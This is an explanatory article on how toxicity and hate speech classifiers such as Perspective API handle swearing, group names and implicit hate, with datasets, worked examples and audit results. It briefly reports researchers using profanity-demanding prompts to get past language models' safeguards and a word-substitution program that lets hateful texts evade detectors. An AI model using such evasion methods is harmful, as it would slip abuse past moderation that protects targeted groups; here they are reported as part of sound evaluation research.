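One of them contains about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. According to *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021), a study of the YouTube comments that children see, 15,294 of the Wikipedia comments are labelled toxic, 8,449 obscene, 7,877 insult, 1,405 identity hate and 478 threat. Only about 17,000 comments have any of these labels, so a flagged comment has about two on average. Comments labelled identity hate make up at most about 9% of the toxic ones. If someone trained a hate speech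 detector on the toxic label, most of its positive examples would therefore not be labelled identity hate.

Another Jigsaw dataset comes from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting company that closed in 2017 and made 1.8 million comments public. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), at least ten annotators rated each comment, and each label's value is the share of annotators who chose it. If seven of ten call a comment toxic and two call it an identity attack, the values are 0.7 and 0.2. For about 450,000 comments, annotators also recorded which identities the text mentions. Researchers can use these records to look for comments like the one about the Muslim landlord, which mention a group but may not attack it.

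Separate labels stop being useful once they are combined into a single score. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), which ranks comments by severity, combines the Wikipedia labels by adding weights: 12 for severe toxic, 9 for identity hate, 8 for threat, 6 for insult, 5 for obscene and 4 for toxic. A comment labelled toxic, obscene and insult gets 15 points, while one labelled toxic and identity hate gets 13. "Dan, you are a useless a***hole" could then rank above "Immigrants are thieves, all of them", unless annotators had also labelled the attack on immigrants an insult.

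### How Perspective defines and produces its scores

Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, applies similar labels automatically. A user submits a text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each requested attribute. The definitions below come from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* and from *perspective package*, the documentation for a third-party program that retrieves the scores.

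| Score | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion |
| Profanity | Swear words |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative comments towards a person or a group |
| Identity attack | Negative or hateful comments that target someone because of their identity |

Other scores cover severe toxicity, threats and sexually explicit language. The insult score covers insults to groups as well as individuals, so to find personal insults, a user would have to look for texts with a high insult score and a low identity attack score.

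Perspective API's main product has always been its toxicity score. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 38 million comments, mostly in English, that people had labelled for toxicity. It is mainly meant to predict a single toxicity score, although its design also allows it to predict subtypes. The model reads text as a sequence of bytes instead of looking up words in a fixed vocabulary, which should help it recognise misspelled or disguised swear words. Older notes in *perspective package* describe the models for insult, profanity and identity attack as experimental, with less training data and testing than the toxicity model.

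The annotators who labelled the training data also followed a looser rule than the public definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason alone. "F*** this printer" is unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion, but an annotator who found it rude could still label it toxic. This may be one reason untargeted swearing gets high toxicity scores.

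Toxicity scores are also easy to misread as the share of people who would find a comment toxic, or as a measure of its severity. Jigsaw scaled the scores using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Few real sites have that many, and where toxic comments are rarer, the same score means a lower chance that a comment is toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant a four-in-five chance in the balanced dataset, or odds of 4 to 1, then on a site where 2% of comments are toxic the odds would be 4 × 2/98, a chance of about 8%.

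### Why reading only the toxicity score merges the categories

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) tracked German political conversations on Twitter from 2015 to 2018, measuring toxicity with Perspective and hate speech with a separate classifier. The two measures followed similar paths, including a sharp rise during the migrant crisis of 2015, so either would have shown much the same changes in the general tone of debate over the four years.

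But the measures can follow similar trends and still differ on individual comments. In an angry month, swearing, personal insults and attacks on groups can all increase, even if they appear in different posts. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) compared Perspective's toxicity and identity attack scores on a set of test sentences. The two scores differed most on harmless profanity, abuse of individuals and reclaimed slurs, all of which tended to get a high toxicity score and a low identity attack score. So Perspective provides information that helps to separate swearing and personal insults from identity-targeted abuse, but anyone who reads only the toxicity score misses it.

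*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports on comments for which Perspective's toxicity score differed sharply from people's ratings. Of the comments that Perspective scored high and people rated low, 82% were in the profanity category (for example, "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff"). Of those that Perspective scored low and people rated high, identity attacks were the largest category, at 39%. These percentages describe only the largest disagreements, so they aren't error rates, and Jigsaw has since replaced the model. Still, a moderator who ranked comments by that score would have seen too much harmless swearing and too few attacks on groups.

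Researchers have relied on the toxicity score in much the same way. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other systems, 61 used it to help evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training text for language models. The other 18 were critiques. Hartmann and colleagues write that later work typically kept only the toxicity score and turned it into a yes-or-no label with an arbitrary threshold. They counted papers by type of use, so their counts don't show how many did this.

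Hartmann and colleagues think the worst cases are studies of hate speech or political incivility that use the toxicity score as their measure without mentioning the difference. A rise in "hate speech" measured this way could just be a rise in swearing. They cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which no threshold gave Perspective an F1 above 0.33 for incivility as judged by human coders.

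If developers remove every text with a high Perspective toxicity score from a language model's training data, they also remove reclaimed slurs and other inoffensive uses of the same words. Evaluating the finished model with Perspective won't reveal the mistake, because the filter and the test share the same errors.

### Perspective's closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind, and that the company won't directly help users move to a replacement. In 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day.

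After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new text with Perspective or repeat an old measurement. Repeating one was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and about 200 changed the other way. The largest increases in score seemed to be for prompts containing slurs. Hartmann and colleagues report that this halved the number of toxic prompts and changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. Comparisons of scores from different years may therefore have measured changes in Perspective.

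Hartmann and colleagues preserved what they could by collecting scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. Each text has six scores, including toxicity, insult, profanity and identity attack. The datasets include Davidson and colleagues' tweets, EDOS and HateCheck, so researchers can still check how well each score matches the human labels. But the archive contains only the 2026 scores, so researchers can't use it to see how an earlier version would have scored these texts or to score new ones.

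Hartmann and colleagues also list ten requirements for a replacement. Its developers should state exactly what it measures and give every version a permanent label. It should take account of who is speaking, whom they are addressing and what came before, and its scores should reflect how much people agree. The developers should also open its training data and labelling instructions to outside checks, keep it independent of any company and find more than one source of funding. Hartmann and colleagues would prefer several tools, each for a particular concept, to another general toxicity score.

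Separate tools would make it harder to confuse swearing with hate by accident. But they might not be enough, since Perspective already offered separate scores and many researchers ignored them. Jigsaw is partly to blame, because it gave each attribute a one-sentence definition and never explained how the attributes fitted together. The researchers who called toxicity "hate speech" are more to blame, because the definition of toxicity doesn't mention groups.

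Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may also look worse than its rivals partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, has the same weakness. Its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, and they warn that it treats profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Newer models that follow a written policy let users choose a narrower definition, but users must then record the exact wording.

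### SWAD: labels on the swear words

Even separate scores for profanity and insult don't show whether the swear word is part of the insult. "F***ing hell, Dan, you're an idiot" should score high on both, although the swearing only expresses exasperation. *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?* (Pamungkas, Basile and Patti, 2020) recorded this difference by labelling each swear word in its Swear Words Abusiveness Dataset (SWAD).

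"Do You Really Want to Hurt Me? Predicting Abusive Swearing in Social Media" separately labels each of 1,511 swear words in 1,320 tweets. These are the tweets in OLID's training data that contained a word from a list of 349 swear words, slurs and sexual terms. A swear word counts as abusive if it contributes to name-calling, harassment, hate speech or bullying and the writer means to insult a person or group. It does not count if it is used for emphasis, humour or venting, if it is a reclaimed slur, or if the writer is only reporting it, as in a complaint that "everyone saying f*** Russ" knew nothing about him.

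Two of the three researchers labelled each word, and the third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 85.7% of the words (kappa 0.71) and disagreed most often about very short or garbled tweets. None of the three was a native English speaker, which may have made slang and reclaimed slurs harder to judge.

They judged 620 of the swear words (41%) abusive and 891 (59%) not abusive. The table compares these judgements with OLID's label for the whole tweet.

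| OLID's label for the tweet | Abusive swear words | Other swear words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 568 | 728 | 1,296 |
| Not offensive | 52 | 163 | 215 |

More than half of the swear words in OLID's offensive tweets were not abusive. Some of those tweets may have been insulting for another reason, but others were probably offensive only because they contained profanity. Pamungkas and colleagues give the example "I was definitely drunk as sh**".

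The bottom row also suggests that OLID's annotators didn't apply their rule consistently. Any profanity should have made a tweet offensive, yet they labelled 209 of the 1,320 tweets "not offensive". Some of those may contain only mild or ambiguous words from the list, such as "hell" or "gay", but one thanks a friend for brightening up a "sh**ty day".

The choice of word was a useful but unreliable clue to whether a use was abusive. The researchers judged f*** abusive in 36% of uses, sh** in 34%, b*tch in 63% and a***hole in 90%. Holgate and colleagues' labellers had found aggression in only 5% of uses of sh**. The two teams asked different questions, and SWAD's higher figure probably also comes from OLID's search terms, which produced a lot of political argument.

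### Whether classifiers can tell abusive swearing from other swearing

Pamungkas and colleagues trained BERT on 90% of the data to label each word in a tweet as an abusive swear word, a non-abusive swear word or not a swear word. On the remaining 10%, the macro-averaged F1 was 0.79. That average is raised by the words that aren't swear words, which are easy to recognise and had an F1 of almost 1. F1 was 0.65 for abusive swear words and 0.72 for non-abusive ones.

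| True label | Predicted abusive | Predicted not abusive | Predicted not a swear word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abusive swear word** | 45 | 19 | 1 | 65 |
| **Other swear word** | 25 | 59 | 0 | 84 |

BERT labelled 104 of the 149 swear words correctly (70%). It wrongly labelled 30% of the harmless ones abusive and missed 31% of the abusive ones. Labelling them all harmless would have got 84 right (56%), so BERT had learned something about the difference, but not enough for a platform to remove posts automatically based on its labels. The test was too small for these percentages to be precise.

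Simpler classifiers show how hard it is to use context. One that was given only the swear word it was judging had an accuracy of 67.5% and an F1 of 0.49 for abusive words. Adding information about neighbouring words, sentiment, emotion, grammar and writing style raised F1 to 0.55 but lowered accuracy slightly, to 67.2%. The classifier found more of the abusive words but also raised more false alarms. The swear word itself remained more useful than any other kind of information.

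Later experiments with a larger version of SWAD, containing 2,577 swear words, tested whether such predictions help detect abusive texts. A model first estimated how abusive each swear word in a tweet was. A BERT classifier then used these estimates and the tweet itself to decide whether the whole tweet was abusive. This significantly improved results on two datasets about misogyny and one about hate against immigrants and women. When a tweet contained several swear words, the lowest estimate was the most useful, perhaps because one friendly use of a swear word is a good sign that the others are friendly too.

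It did not improve results on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, where the task is to separate hate from merely offensive language. The model rated swear words in both classes as highly abusive. This is expected because SWAD gives the same label to a swear word in a personal insult and one in an attack on a group. A classifier can learn from SWAD that "F*** this printer" is harmless, but not how to tell whether an insult to Dan is about his behaviour or his nationality.

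### The six sentences under each design

The table shows the labels that careful annotators would probably give the six example sentences under the written definitions. Perspective's actual scores could be quite different.

| Sentence | OLID | Labels like Jigsaw's | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "F*** this printer, it has jammed again." | Offensive, untargeted | Profanity, perhaps toxicity | "F***": not abusive |
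| "My wife and I are proud old d*kes." | Not offensive, or offensive and untargeted | None, or profanity | "d*kes": not abusive |
| "Dan, you are a useless a***hole." | Offensive, individual | Toxicity, profanity, insult | "a***hole": abusive |
| "Dan, you are the stupidest man in this office." | Offensive, individual | Toxicity, insult | No swear word to label |
| "Immigrants are f***ing thieves, all of them." | Offensive, group | Toxicity, profanity, insult, identity attack | "f***ing": abusive |
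| "Immigrants are thieves, all of them." | Offensive, group | Toxicity, insult, identity attack | No swear word to label |

Only the Jigsaw labels separate the profane attack on immigrants from the one without swearing while still recording both as identity attacks. Researchers can use such labels to check directly whether a classifier misses more attacks when they contain no swear words. SWAD can't be used for this because it doesn't include the attack without swearing.

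SWAD is the most informative about the reclaimed slur because its rules explicitly cover such uses, whereas an annotator working with OLID would have to decide whether "d*kes" is profanity in a sentence that insults nobody. Toxicity is the least informative label in the table because it applies to both insults, both attacks, and perhaps the printer example.

Unlike OLID, the Jigsaw labels still do not record whether the target is one person or a group. "Dan, you are as stupid as every other Pole" and "Poles are stupid" would both be labelled as insults and identity attacks. A platform that wants to warn Dan, or let him report the post himself, needs to know that someone has attacked him personally. To record all of this, annotators would have to answer separate questions about swearing, the target and the reason for the attack, as they do in some newer checklist schemes.

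## Why classifiers rely on swear words and group names

A classifier learns whatever separates the labelled examples in its training data, even if that has little to do with the definition the labellers used. If swear words are common in the hateful examples and rare in the others, the classifier will treat swearing as evidence of hate.

### A worked example

Suppose developers train a program that only counts words on 1,000 hateful posts and 4,000 neutral ones. For each word, the program divides the share of hateful posts that contain it by the share of neutral posts that do. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the word's weight, the amount it adds to the log-odds that a post is hateful. The counts below are invented.

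| Word | Hateful posts | Neutral posts | Ratio of shares | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f*** or f***ing | 400 (40%) | 80 (2%) | 20 | 3.00 |
| immigrants | 40 (4%) | 80 (2%) | 2 | 0.69 |
| thieves | 3 (0.3%) | 8 (0.2%) | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| printer | 1 (0.1%) | 8 (0.2%) | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Every other word is equally common in both classes, so its weight is zero. The program starts at −1.39, the logarithm of 1,000/4,000, adds the weights of the words in a post, and converts the total to a probability as logistic regression does. For "F*** this printer, it has jammed again", the total is −1.39 + 3.00 − 0.69 = 0.92, which gives a probability of 0.71. For "Immigrants are thieves, all of them", it is −1.39 + 0.69 + 0.41 = −0.29, which gives a probability of 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags the complaint about the printer and misses the attack on immigrants.

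Different training data would change these results. Suppose the developers replace 720 of the neutral posts with harmless swearing, so that f*** appears in 20% of neutral posts and its weight falls to 0.69. They also replace 80 of the hateful posts with attacks on immigrants that make various accusations but contain no swearing. "Immigrants" then appears in 12% of hateful posts, and its weight rises to 1.79.

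| Sentence | Original data | With more harmless swearing | With more clean attacks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| "F*** this printer, it has jammed again." | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Immigrants are f***ing thieves, all of them." | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| "Immigrants are thieves, all of them." | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| "My parents are immigrants." | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Adding harmless swearing to the training data stops the classifier from wrongly flagging a profane complaint about a printer. Adding more attacks on a group lets it catch an attack that contains no swear words, but it then also flags someone who mentions that their parents belong to that group. A classifier that only adds up scores for individual words can't represent who is accusing whom of what, so it ends up relying on the group's name instead of the swear word.

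### Where the skew comes from

Abuse is rare, so researchers usually search for it instead of sampling posts at random. Davidson and colleagues' tweets, for example, all contained a term from a word list. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed how much such searches can distort a dataset. Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset, one of the most widely used, contains many sexist tweets about women commentating on sport. The words most strongly associated with abuse in it include "commentator", "football" and "announcer".

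Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. When they removed 25 irrelevant topic words from the dataset, the classifier's F1 on the dataset itself fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so part of the original score came from recognising the topic. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the dataset's sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones.

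Keyword searches don't fully explain the association between swearing and abuse. Wiegand and colleagues examined a Twitter dataset that was close to a random sample, and the ten words most associated with abuse were all swear words, slurs or insults. Swearing is therefore a real clue to abuse. But they had merged each dataset's categories into a single "abuse" class, so the result doesn't show that swearing is an equally good clue to attacks on groups.

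Merging hate and swearing into one class is one cause of the problem. If the developers in the worked example counted all 80 neutral posts containing f*** as positive, no neutral post would contain the word, and the program would treat it as near-certain evidence of the positive class. That would be correct for a class defined as "hate or swearing", but it leads to mistakes when somebody uses the program to detect hate speech.

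Such detectors are in wide use. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, reviewed the seven most downloaded hate speech detectors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They rejected three because their definitions didn't fit hate speech or were missing, including one that counted rude humour, personal attacks and profanity as hate. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, had a similar problem with datasets in English, French and Greek, many of which included profanity and personal insults. They couldn't rely on the original labels, so they relabelled 1,600 texts themselves.

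A shortage of harmless examples affects group names much as it affects swear words. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so well over half the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. The method in the worked example would give "gay" a weight of about 2.5, not far below the invented weight for f***.

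Wrong labels make a shortage worse. Suppose the labellers in the worked example reacted to the swear word and marked 40 of the 80 harmless posts containing f*** as hateful. These errors would make up less than 1% of the 5,000 labels but would roughly double the word's ratio, from 20 to about 42. Labellers who mistake African American English for abuse can similarly teach a classifier to penalise the dialect.

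### Why reading context only partly helps

Neural networks such as BERT represent each word differently depending on the words around it, so they can in principle tell swearing at a printer from swearing at immigrants. But training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions disagree with the labels. If the presence of a swear word gives the right answer for nearly every training text, the model makes few errors from which it could learn the distinction. Dixon and colleagues offer this explanation for their own neural network, which could use context but still gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

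Shen and colleagues provide some evidence on harmless swearing. They had six language models write good and bad things about 34 groups, and people labelled the 7,838 usable texts as hateful or not. Among the harmless texts, 53% of GPT-4's contained profanity, compared with 17% of those by the older GPT-3.5. Some praised a group as "f***ing amazing". The Perspective classifier classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts as harmless, but only 46.3% of GPT-4's.

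These errors came from Perspective's identity attack score, which isn't meant to measure swearing. The swearing may not be the only cause, since GPT-4's texts were also harder to read and had a more varied vocabulary. GPT-4 doesn't usually write like this. To get around the models' safeguards, the researchers used prompts that demanded constant profanity. The texts are best seen as a severe test because their friendly remarks about groups are full of swear words.

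Newer language models seem to do somewhat better. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They had GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, relabel the original texts using the United Nations' definition and a warning that profanity doesn't necessarily imply hate. It labelled 748 of the 4,197 harmless texts hateful (18%), while Perspective's published precision and recall imply about 22%. It also missed fewer hateful texts than Perspective. Some of the 748 may be errors in the human labels, since disagreements were most common on texts by OPT, an older model, where the human labellers had also agreed least.

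Detectors that depend on particular words are easy to evade. Shen and colleagues ran 120 hateful texts through a program that replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms. It changed about 12% of the words on average, and about 97% of the texts then got past Perspective. Becker and colleagues found almost the same success rate, but some of the rewritten texts no longer attacked the original group. When they stopped the program from changing group names, its success rate fell by about nine percentage points.

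### False alarms caused by group names

Dixon and colleagues were among the first to measure this kind of bias in text classifiers. They wrote sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"), and filled them with the names of different groups to make 77,000 sentences. A fair classifier should make about the same proportion of errors whichever name fills the blank. They added up the differences between the false positive rate for each name and the overall rate.

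Templates are a narrow test because few people write sentences like these. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identities, along with measures that don't depend on a threshold. With these measures, researchers can detect when a classifier scores harmless comments about one group higher than those about another, even if neither set crosses the threshold.

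Later studies suggest that the bias is still common. Shen and colleagues hid one word at a time and recorded how much a detector's score changed. "Gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, for OpenAI's moderation service and for TweetHate, a neural network trained on 13 Twitter datasets. This result doesn't prove bias, and errors on harmless texts are better evidence, because a detector should respond to the name of the group under attack. Without the word "immigrants", for example, "Immigrants are thieves" may no longer be an attack on a protected group.

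Becker and colleagues report that Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hate but wrongly flagged 508, a precision of 0.15. In one harmless text that detectors flagged, the writer called gay people awesome and was glad to be gay. Eight of the nine detectors did badly on texts about gay people.

But 508 to 87 is not a reliable estimate of Perspective's usual performance. Becker and colleagues chose new thresholds to maximise each detector's F1, and they attribute the result to those thresholds because the pattern disappeared when they repeated the analysis with the original study's results. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the dataset. Their method could have produced at most 486 texts about gay people (six prompts, three repeats, nine language models and three ways of prompting each), fewer than the 595 that Perspective supposedly flagged. The count may include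 human-written comments, which they also tested, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

A classifier can be biased even though the threshold affects which texts it flags. If harmless texts about gay people tend to score just below the usual threshold, lowering it slightly will flag many of them but leave harmless texts about other groups unflagged.

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries in 2024 to five commercial moderation services, run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. In one experiment, they replaced the name of a minority group with that of the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Words for LGBTQ+ people raised the hate score on every service, and "gay" was among the words that raised it most. But words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white". In another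 test, Google's service was the most indiscriminate, labelling 385 of 400 texts about Jews toxic. Half of the texts were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200.

They then read a sample of 928 false alarms and classified them by apparent cause. For each cause, the table gives the lowest and highest share of false alarms among the five services.

| Apparent cause of the false alarm | Share of false alarms |
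|---|---|
| Group name in an otherwise neutral sentence | 6–27% |
| Descriptive statement | 9–35% |
| Slur | 5–23% |
| Counter-speech, which challenges someone else's hate | 6–9% |
| Profanity | 2–6% |
| Actually hateful, in the coders' view | 2–13% |

The test data may explain why profanity looks like a minor cause here. One of the two datasets, ToxiGen, is partly machine-written and focuses on indirect statements about minorities, so it gives classifiers few chances to misjudge ordinary swearing. In the other, HateXplain, swear words were among the words that most often led Perspective and Microsoft's service to flag harmless texts. Two coders judged why each system had failed, and their agreement was only fair to good (a kappa of 0.61), so small differences between the categories are not very reliable.

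The bias can also persist in newer training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the study's neutral group names were labelled hateful.

### Attacks that contain no swear words

In the datasets closest to random samples, about three quarters of the abusive texts contained at least one word from Wiegand and colleagues' list of abusive words. In three datasets collected by topic, between a third and a half did. No list is complete, so the real shares are probably higher. But labellers may notice abuse more easily when it contains a familiar insult, which would make abuse without one seem rarer than it is.

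Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit shows how often commercial services miss implicit hate. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts that express stereotypes, contain a lot of it, while the hate in Civil Comments is mostly explicit. One ToxiGen text, for example, claims that a person's worth depends on the melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a race.

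| Service | Missed in ToxiGen | Missed in SBIC | Missed in Civil Comments | Harmless ToxiGen texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 25% | 8% | 7% |
| Google | 36% | 22% | 2% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 33% or 54% | 53% | 26% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 42% | 28% | 16% |
| Perspective | 75% | 55% | 21% | 1% |

The two figures for OpenAI differ because the published results are inconsistent. The paper gives a miss rate of 33%, but half the texts were hateful, so the reported accuracy of 70% implies a miss rate of about 54%. For the other services, the reported miss rates and accuracy are consistent.

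All five services missed a larger share of the hate in both datasets of implicit hate than in Civil Comments. Google's miss rates are low only because it flagged so many harmless texts, including 58% of those in Civil Comments.

Some misses come from the choice of threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but it gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one in 83% of possible pairs. It flagged only 1% of the harmless texts, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate with a moderate increase in false alarms, though no threshold would have separated the two classes completely.

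The services also missed some abuse because they gave lower scores to texts containing words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health", even when the text used them to belittle a group. This is the same mistake as flagging the printer complaint, with a pleasant word in place of a swear word. Unfamiliar names for a group accounted for another 8% to 15% of the misses that the coders examined.

*SoftHateBench* (2026) suggests that newer systems still have trouble detecting polite hostility. Its 4,745 test cases are openly hateful positions on 28 target groups, rewritten as reasonable-sounding arguments for blaming or excluding the group. Specialised detectors, general language models and models built for safety all caught less of this material than of the openly hateful versions.

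Whether a platform should catch all of this hostility is less clear. The benchmark's subtitle calls it "policy-compliant", and a rule that banned every argument for excluding a group could also remove ordinary debate about immigration. A classifier that allows such a text may be following the platform's rules correctly, even if the writer's views are hateful.

### When training and test definitions differ

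Testing a classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on shows how much it has learned about abuse in general. Wiegand and colleagues did this with six datasets, using the same simple classifier each time and merging all the labels into "abuse" and "no abuse". The table names each dataset after its first author, except for the Wikipedia comments, which come from a Jigsaw competition.

| Training data | Abusive texts with a listed abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other five |
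|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 77% | 0.88 | 0.60–0.86 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 76% | 0.87 | 0.61–0.85 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 65% | 0.83 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 51% | 0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | 44% | 0.80 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 33% | 0.70 | 0.56–0.69 |

The classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments and on Founta's tweets did well on each other's data, probably because both datasets contain a lot of explicit abuse and the same familiar insults help identify it in each. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset did fairly well when tested on that dataset, but never scored above 0.62 on the others.

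More advanced models have also done worse on new datasets. According to Yin and Zubiaga, two studies of earlier neural networks found that macro-averaged F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, dropped by around 30 points or more on a new dataset. For BERT, the drop ranged from 2 to 30 points, depending on which datasets were used for training and testing.

One likely reason is that the labels mean different things in different datasets. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2020 study in which Fortuna and colleagues compared labels by averaging numerical representations of the words in each label's texts. "Hate speech" in Davidson and colleagues' data was very different from "hate speech", "racism" and "sexism" in Waseem and Hovy's, but relatively close to "identity hate" in the Wikipedia comments. The comparison is based on vocabulary, so datasets on different topics could look different even if their labellers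 followed the same rule.

A low score on another dataset therefore has at least two possible explanations. The classifier may have relied on clues such as "football" that don't work elsewhere, or it may have learned one definition correctly and been tested on another, as would happen if it were trained on GermEval and tested on HASOC. Relabelling the test data under a single definition, as Liartis and colleagues did, rules out the second explanation but takes a lot of work.

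### What changes in training can achieve

Dixon and colleagues tried adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data as non-toxic examples. The passages mentioned the groups most over-represented in toxic comments. Because short comments were more likely to be toxic, they added enough passages of each length to bring the share of toxic comments for each group name into line with the rest of the data. They checked 1,000 of the article texts and found that 99.5% were non-toxic.

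| | Original data | With random passages | With passages naming groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap in false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Total gap in false negative rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| Chance of ranking a toxic comment above a harmless one | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The gap in false positives fell by 29%, with almost no loss of overall performance. Adding random passages didn't help, so the benefit came from the mentions of groups and not from the extra data. The totals probably add together the ten copies of each model that Dixon and colleagues trained, because the differences across 51 names can't sum to more than 51 for a single model. If so, the average gap for a name fell from about 15 percentage points to 10.

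That is a useful improvement from adding less than 4% to the training data, but most of the bias remained. Encyclopaedia articles also rarely contain remarks like "I'm gay and I love this song", let alone friendly swearing. Harmless posts from the platform itself should be better examples, though people would have to find and label them.

Examples written to fool a classifier may help more. The detector LFTW was trained on such examples from the Dynamic dataset. Its F1 was 0.71 on GPT-4's texts, many of them full of harmless swearing, compared with 0.62 for Perspective. TweetHate, which was trained on 13 datasets, scored 0.82. The detectors differ in other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of either approach, but variety in the training data seems to matter.

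Another option is to reduce the influence of group names directly. In the last version of the worked example, setting the weight of "immigrants" to zero would lower the score for "My parents are immigrants" from 0.60 to 0.20, but it would also lower the score for "Immigrants are thieves, all of them" from 0.69 to 0.27, so the program would miss the attack again. A group's name shows whom a text is attacking, so removing it loses useful information, unlike removing a word such as "football". The loss should be smaller for a model that uses context, if training reduces its reliance on the name alone but still lets it use the name together with the accusation.

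Developers can also train a single model to predict both whether a text is hateful and whom it targets. The complaint about the printer would then be labelled "no target", so training would penalise the model for treating its swear word as a sign of an attack on people. Pamungkas and colleagues tried a related step, estimating how abusive each swear word was, but it didn't help to separate hate from offence in Davidson and colleagues' tweets. Target labels might do better on those tweets, but only if they also record the reason for the attack, which OLID's labels don't.

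Implicit abuse probably needs its own training data. *Implicitly abusive language*, a position paper, argues that existing datasets make this kind of abuse hard to learn and proposes dividing it into subtypes and studying each separately. This seems sensible, since a classifier that has learned to recognise negative stereotypes won't necessarily recognise a sarcastic compliment.

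## Tests that change one feature of a sentence at a time

Researchers test whether a classifier flags posts for a swear word, a group name or an attack by writing short sentences that differ in one respect. They then check whether the classifier's answer changes when it should. An overall score doesn't separate these causes, and real posts often differ in all three.

### How HateCheck was built

HateCheck has 29 such tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues chose them from 59 candidates, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems flag people who quote hate to condemn it, so two tests cover this kind of counter-speech. The researchers left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

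Each harmless sentence is a slightly changed version of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Swear words and slurs have separate tests, so a failure on one can't be due to the other.

Most of the sentences come from templates such as "I hate ___", filled in with the names of seven groups. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five per sentence. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the original 3,901 sentences. The researchers removed the other 22, along with all other sentences from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful.

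### Results for the first four systems

Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and one on Founta and colleagues' set of about 100,000 tweets. In both datasets, they counted every label except "hateful" as non-hateful. They also tested Perspective's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. They counted any SiftNinja hate speech rating above "no hate" as a flag. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly.

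| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Hate with swearing | 83 | 73 | 100 | 1 |
| Insults and threats to individuals (not hateful) | 28 | 55 | 85 | 100 |
| Attacks on non-protected groups (not hateful) | 36 | 60 | 63 | 98 |
| Reclaimed slurs (not hateful) | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
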